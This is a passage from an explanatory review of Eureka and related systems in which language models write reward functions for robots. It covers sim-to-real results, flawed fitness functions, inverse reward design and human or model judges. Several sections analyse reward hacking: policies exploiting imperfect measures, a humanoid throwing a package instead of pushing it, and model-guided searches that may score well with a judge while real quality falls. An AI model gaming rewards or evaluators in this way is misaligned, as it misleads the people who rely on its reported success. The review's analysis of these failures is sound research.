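The second test used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with three fingers and a thumb. The task was to turn a cube in the palm as far as possible in 20 seconds. The policy could sense the hand's joint angles but not the cube.

The human design turned the cube by 3.24 radians, about half a turn, and never dropped it. DrEureka's best policy turned it by 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, also without a drop. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube by 4.67 radians and held it for 16.3 seconds, so a typical one was faster than the human design but less reliable.

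The paper's introduction describes the best result as "nearly 300% more" rotation, but the increase is 190%, to 2.9 times as much. The results section correctly gives the figure as nearly three times.

The two rewards also differ in how much they increase with speed. The human reward stops increasing at 0.25 radians per second, or 5 radians in 20 seconds, so its policy gains nothing by rotating faster. Ma and colleagues chose the same target for their prompt because the simulator measured fast rotation badly. They write that the policy gets no explicit reward for going faster, which is true of F. But the rotation term in the reward GPT-4 wrote is 0.25 at the target speed and keeps rising above it, towards 1.25. The contest measured total rotation, which favours GPT-4's reward.

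GPT-4's cube reward also has no term for smooth movement, although the prompt specified a smooth and steady policy. It penalises moving the cube out of place, dropping it, and letting the fingers stray from their starting position. Unlike the human-written reward, it doesn't penalise torque or the work the motors do.

### Walking on a yoga ball

Ma and colleagues had the Go1 balance and walk on a 34-inch yoga ball, a task with no existing design to copy. Their simulator could only model the ball as a rigid solid, so they told GPT-4 that the real ball was hollow, bouncy and soft, and asked it to allow for this when choosing the ranges for randomizing the simulation. GPT-4 varied properties including the ball's mass, friction and bounciness.

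The reward increases with the robot's height above the ball and with how close its feet are to the top of the ball. Both terms hardly change over distances of less than a metre, so the reward is close to a fixed bonus for every moment the robot stays up, minus penalties for large or abrupt actions. Reward reflection helped produce this function. In one published revision, GPT-4 doubled the height term, changed its formula and made the penalty for abrupt actions five times as large, and the average score during training rose from 116 to 408.

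In the lab, the robot balanced on a real ball for 15.4 seconds on average, longer than the 10.7 seconds in simulation, where training conditions varied widely and included random pushes. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on the ball for over four minutes on grass, pavements and wooden bridges. It also coped with kicks to the ball and slow deflation.

A person held the robot on a leash, which Ma and colleagues were careful to keep horizontal so that it gave no lift. But a horizontal leash can still resist sideways drift, which is a common way to come off a ball. The paper reports no run with another method and no success rate for the outdoor trials, so the result shows that the approach can work on a new task but doesn't measure how well.

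### How much people contributed

The paper describes DrEureka as a pipeline "without human intervention", which is accurate for the steps between the prompt and the 16 trained policies, but people did a good deal of the work before and after. They chose the torso height of 0.34 metres and the cube's target speed. For the yoga ball, they told GPT-4 to scale any torque penalty by about 0.00001, because torque values are very large in that simulation. They weighed the real cube and put its mass, 0.046 kg, in the prompt, and GPT-4 chose a range of 0.04 to 0.05 kg. They also decided which parameters GPT-4 could randomise, including several that the earlier human designs had left fixed. After training, they ran every policy on the robot to find the best.

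Ma and colleagues say that exactly how DrEureka ranks against human designers matters less than whether it is useful, since people and language models arrive at their designs in such different ways. Their evidence supports its usefulness well. DrEureka produced working policies on two robots for which researchers had already put effort into good designs, and on a task that had no such design.

### Later work on real robots

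Language models have since written rewards for more difficult hardware. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used an extended version of Eureka to train an Allegro Hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand had to rotate objects about three axes, with its palm facing up or down. Eureka's original prompt failed completely on this task with all five language models tested. The simulation exposed more than 70 variables, and Eureka added a fixed success bonus that could be far too large or too small relative to the rest of the reward. Field and colleagues listed every variable in the prompt and let the model scale both the bonus and a penalty for failure.

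Three of the resulting policies were tested on the real hand with ten household objects. The best, trained with a reward by DeepSeek-R1, averaged 1.37 full rotations per attempt, against 0.99 for a carefully tuned human reward. The other two reached 1.28 and 1.18. DeepSeek-R1's policy was far ahead of the human-designed one in some hand positions but slightly behind in two of the six. The human-designed policy held the object longest in simulation, but all three of the others held it longer on the real hand. Most generated rewards still failed in short training runs, even with the improved prompt. The share that achieved the task was 84% for GPT-4o but between 10% and 31% for the other models.

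Some of the DrEureka team later moved from rewards to training environments. *Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept the reward fixed and had GPT-4o write obstacle courses as code. Eight policies train in parallel, each on its own set of courses. The system then tests each policy on all the courses written so far, and GPT-4o revises the courses that produced the best policy. Five rounds took about a day on eight graphics processors and cost about $15 in GPT-4o fees.

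A real Go1 trained this way jumped gaps of up to 75 cm, climbed boxes over 50 cm high and walked up a 30-degree ramp. It generally did better than a policy trained on human-designed courses. That policy often tripped the motor protection and damaged the robot on the ramp, so Liang and colleagues did not finish those trials. The human-designed courses came from earlier parkour research that used a robot with stronger motors, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

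Other systems have a language model build the whole simulated task. In *AnyTask* (2025), the model writes the task, a check for success and the programs that generate training data. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports that policies trained on this data succeeded 44% of the time on eight real tasks. It also covers PyRUA-DataFarm, in which a coding agent rebuilds a real task in simulation from a single recorded attempt. On five two-armed tasks, policies trained on PyRUA-DataFarm's simulated episodes succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human-controlled demonstrations.

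In *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), AI agents set up the simulation, write the reward, choose the randomisation and train the policy. Given the same language model and computing time, Eureka matched HARBOR on lifting a box and came close on grasping, but it never succeeded at stacking cubes or putting an object in a drawer. The researchers tested only HARBOR's policies on real robots, with ten trials per task. Policies trained in one simulator, IsaacLab, scored between 89% and 100% in simulation and succeeded in 5 to 9 of the ten real trials. For box lifting, policies from IsaacLab and another simulator, MJLab, both scored 100% in simulation, but on the real robot the IsaacLab policy succeeded in eight of ten trials and the MJLab policy in two. HARBOR relied on recordings from the real robot to tune the simulator's physics, and on people's feedback to adjust the randomisation.

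Researchers can also check a reward on real-world data without running a new policy on the robot. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers steered a real robot through successful and failed attempts, then computed the generated rewards on the recordings. A good reward should score the successful attempt higher. Rewards written with the paper's method did so about 96.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for rewards from a plain prompt and 50% for guessing. This test can expose a bad reward safely, but it doesn't show that a policy trained on a good one would transfer to the real robot.

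In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed the need for transfer from simulation by having coding agents improve policies directly on real robots. The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins into 4 mm holes, with up to eight retries allowed per attempt. Pin insertion took about 40 minutes to learn with eight robots working in parallel, compared with more than an hour and a half with one. Real conditions were still harder than simulated ones. All three agents tested could push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

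ENPIRE's agents also write the reward, a program that checks from camera images and other sensor readings whether an attempt succeeded. People supply the few minutes of recorded successes and failures that the agents need to build it, then assess the program before the robots start to learn from it.

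## Reward specification: what Eureka leaves to people

Getting a robot to do what someone wants involves two easily confused problems. Reward specification means stating the goal in a form that a machine can optimise, which includes choosing the fitness function F. Reward design starts once someone has chosen F. Eureka automates reward design, but people still have to supply the specification.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fitness function F that people can easily define, and they give "running in a stable gait" as a goal that is hard to express mathematically. They think people can easily define F for a wide range of robot tasks, including all their benchmark tasks. But some of the benchmark fitness functions leave out much of what the task descriptions specify.

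### Gaps between the task and F

The clearest case is Kettle. According to the task description, the robot should hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and pour the water from the kettle into the bucket. Small balls represent the water. F is 1 when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket and 0 otherwise. F does not depend on the kettle's tilt or the balls' positions, so it counts holding a full, upright kettle with its spout beside the bucket as success.

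This changes the meaning of one of Eureka's best results, the GPT-4 revision that raised success on Kettle from 11% to 91%. Both the human-written reward and the revision use only the positions of the fingers, the handles and the spout, so neither rewards tipping the kettle or getting water into the bucket. The policies may have poured some water anyway, but the 91% isn't evidence that they did. This gap came from the benchmark, which supplied both F and the human reward, and not from GPT-4.

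The bottle task has a similar gap. In its description, the two hands must cooperate so that the cap does not fall, but F counts any cap more than 0.03 units from the bottle as a success, even one on the floor. All four door tasks have descriptions that contradict their names. DoorCloseInward and DoorCloseOutward are described as opening a closed door, and DoorOpenInward and DoorOpenOutward as closing an open one. GPT-4 read the descriptions, but Eureka ranked the rewards by F, so F determined which way the door had to move.

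### When a search selects for F's errors

A measure's flaws matter more as more effort goes into maximising it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The survey argues that optimisation will eventually exploit any imperfect measure used as a reward, which leaves open whether this happens within Eureka's 400 candidates.

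For that to happen, at least one candidate reward has to lead PPO to an unwanted behaviour that scores well on F. That behaviour must also score higher than the intended one, perhaps just because it is easier to learn. If one generated reward in a hundred produced such a policy, 400 independent candidates would include at least one 98% of the time, and the search would select it if it got the top score. Eureka's candidates are not independent, which can make this worse, because once a flawed reward gets the top score in a round, all 16 rewards in the next round are revisions of it.

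On many tasks the conditions don't hold. The description steers GPT-4 towards the intended behaviour, and doing the task properly is often the easiest way to score. When Lee and colleagues ran Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks, its policies mostly followed the instructions. The problems arose on the longer humanoid tasks, including the one in which the robot threw a package to its target. The robot was supposed to stand behind the package, keep in contact with it and push. F measured only whether the package arrived, and reward reflection contains only numbers, so GPT-4 could not detect the throw.

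It is unclear whether a person would have done better on that task. Lee and colleagues write in one passage that the human-written reward also led to kicking or throwing, and in another that the humanoid reached the box but failed to deliver it.

F does protect against a different kind of reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward without doing the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every term added to a shaped reward is something else a policy can exploit, and GPT-4's rewards often have several such terms. A policy that exploits them and neglects the task will usually get a low F, so Eureka will discard that reward. But if F itself counts the exploit as a success, the search can't filter it out.

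### A person's comments instead of F

Ma and colleagues also tried Eureka without the fitness function F, on a humanoid learning to run. GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time instead of 16. A person watched the trained policy and typed a comment, which replaced reward reflection. The comments were in everyday language so that people without expertise could give them.

GPT-4's first reward gave credit for forward speed and penalized energy use, falling and pushing joints to their limits. The humanoid moved forward in squat jumps. When the person asked for running, GPT-4 added terms for alternating the legs, staying upright and not jumping. The humanoid then alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, in what looked like a duck walk. GPT-4 next added a penalty for a low torso and a bonus for height, and the humanoid hopped along on one foot.

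For the fourth version, GPT-4 added a penalty for uneven use of the legs but dropped the previous version's low-torso penalty. The person noticed and asked for it back, and GPT-4 restored it. GPT-4 had also dropped the height bonus in the fourth version, but nobody mentioned this and the bonus was not restored.

The code had other faults that the comments didn't address. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses entries 54 and 55 in the list of observations, which are the forces at two joints, but the force-sensor readings start at entry 75. The term for alternating legs is the difference between two joint angles at a single moment, so a robot can earn it by holding the joints apart without alternating them. That may have encouraged the one-legged hop. Both terms stayed in the reward through the fifth version. The person could see what was wrong with the gait, but finding these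 mistakes would have required checking the code against the simulator.

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the final policy shaped by comments and one of a policy trained with the best ordinary Eureka reward. The students had varied experience of reinforcement learning and no part in the research. Fifteen preferred the policy shaped by comments, although its forward speed was 26% lower (5.58 against 7.53).

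If the viewers had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 4% of the time. The preference is therefore probably real, but viewers compared only two videos, each from one policy, and the comments came from a single sequence of five rewards. Another person's comments might have led to a worse gait, or to a better one in fewer steps. The comparison also put ordinary Eureka at a disadvantage, because it followed an instruction to run as fast as possible and its F measured only progress. The test is better evidence that this F described good running poorly than that comments reliably produce it.

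### Does Eureka make specification easier?

It arguably does, because people often recognise a bad gait more easily than they can define a good one, and Eureka lets them respond in plain words. They can also give it a rough draft of a reward that uses the variables they care about, and leave GPT-4 to work out how to combine them. Because the reward is code, a person can read it and ask for a missing line, as happened with the torso penalty. This isn't possible with a reward model, which is a neural network trained on people's choices. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *REvolve* for safety-critical uses such as driving.

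One objection is that people still have to specify the behavior they want, but now do so in the fitness function F and the prompt. For DrEureka's walking robot, people had to write a prompt that described a safe gait in detail, including the height of the torso. With a policy trained without that prompt, the robot fell on its face. Readable code also helps only if the reader catches the errors, and the names and comments in GPT-4's code can make errors harder to catch. For example, the code for the Shadow Hand included a speed penalty that shrank as speed increased.

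The drawer task's F was easy to write but nearly useless as a training reward. Hazra and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the need for F a chicken-and-egg problem, arguing that anyone able to write a good fitness function could write a good reward just as easily. Their objection is stronger for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to say what counts as doing well. Even there, they wrote fitness functions for all three of their own tasks to compare methods.

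With Eureka, acting on a correction takes much less work, but someone still has to watch the robot, see that something is wrong and know what they wanted instead.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

An older proposal assumes that people will get the specification wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, not as a definition of it. The reward is good evidence only about the situations the designer had in mind.

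"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to cross a map to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt and grass, and writes a reward that encourages reaching the target and favours dirt over grass. The real map also has lava. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it.

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. It represents the true reward as a set of weights, w, one for each feature, such as the amount of grass crossed. The probability of a given w after seeing the written reward is proportional to:

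P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability that w is the true reward. φ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in training, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. β represents the designer's assumed competence. Z(w) corrects for how well the other rewards the designer could have written would have done.

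No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ is always 0 and the lava weight has no effect on the formula. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. The robot samples many possible true rewards and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across them, which keeps it away from the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps that were 5% lava and measured how often the robot entered it. With simple terrain labels, the method reliably avoided lava. It also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors gave matching readings in training, but one classified lava as target and the other as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw measurements and no label for lava. The method still worked well when the designer's reward used those measurements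 directly, but much less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it hasn't seen before, such as a pot of gold. The method is also slow, since it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, and the 2017 version handles only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxed the last restriction. It requires only a starting distribution over possible rewards and a feasible way to update it.

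Eureka treats F as the definition of success. Inverse reward design would instead treat the 0.05 threshold in Kettle as a clue that someone wants water poured, and would leave the value of holding the kettle upright uncertain. That would work only if the robot's observations included the kettle's tilt or the water, and if some of the possible rewards depended on them.

### Replacing F with a judge

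Later methods keep Eureka's loop of writing, training and revising but have people or another model judge the behaviour. Hazra and colleagues' REvolve uses human judges. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions in each of seven generations. Ten volunteers per generation each compare 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work. An Elo system, used to rate chess players, converts their choices into a fitness score for each reward, and the ticked comments go into GPT-4's next prompt. REvolve also keeps several groups of rewards and combines parts of different rewards, whereas Eureka revises only the best one from the latest round.

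To separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the search, Hazra and colleagues ran both REvolve and Eureka with human feedback and with a written F. A new group of people then compared the best policies on simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. These are the Elo scores, with every policy starting at 1500:

| Method | Driving | Running | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
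| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| REvolve, written F | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, written F | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback raised Eureka's score by 79 to 123 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 61% to 67% of comparisons. The gain appeared on every task, but the researchers ran each method with only two random seeds. The feedback also requires a lot of labor and computation. Each generation takes about 200 comparisons, and training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

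The driving results show how a written F can miss a failure. In a test with heavier traffic, a policy trained with REvolve's reward scored 0.68 on the written fitness function, not far below the human driver's 0.75. But the policy lasted an average of 135 steps, while the human completed all 1,000 steps of the drive.

*ICPL* (2024) describes a similar method, in-context preference learning, in which a language model writes rewards and a person picks among videos of the results. One task was to make a humanoid jump. A simple measure, such as whether the humanoid left the ground, would probably have selected a policy that only made it lift its legs. The volunteer passed over that policy in the first round and chose one in which the humanoid seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, though it never left the ground and would have failed the simple measure. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the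 humanoid was bending its legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. This was a single trial, though, and human votes were also the final measure.

Human judges are slow, so other systems use a vision-language model, which can take in images or video as well as text. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team from Eureka's, combined one with human feedback for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. A language model wrote the rewards from text instructions, and the vision-language model compared the resulting behaviour. The system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent, and some new driving behaviours. Racing has an obvious measure of success, so matching GT Sophy is weaker evidence about reward specification than the new behaviours are.

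Lee and colleagues built Reward Design Agent in response to cases like the thrown package. It uses a vision-language model to split the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and keeping contact with it. The model then uses videos of each trained policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each score. The system selects the reward with the highest average score in each round. The model can also rewrite a vague subtask before it revises the reward, for example by changing "push the package" to "push the package gently". With this method, the humanoid pushed the package as instructed. The system had a lower success rate than Eureka on some tasks, which Lee and colleagues accept because they wanted behavior that follows the instruction.

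Their evidence that the policies follow the instructions more closely comes mainly from GPT-4.1, which judged the policies' behaviour. A search guided by one vision-language model may produce behaviour that looks good to another for reasons a person wouldn't share. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this problem in text generation, where a model that repeatedly revises its output to satisfy another model can keep scoring higher while the real quality falls. A panel of people who had no part in the search, like the one Hazra and colleagues used, would better test whether this also happens with robots.
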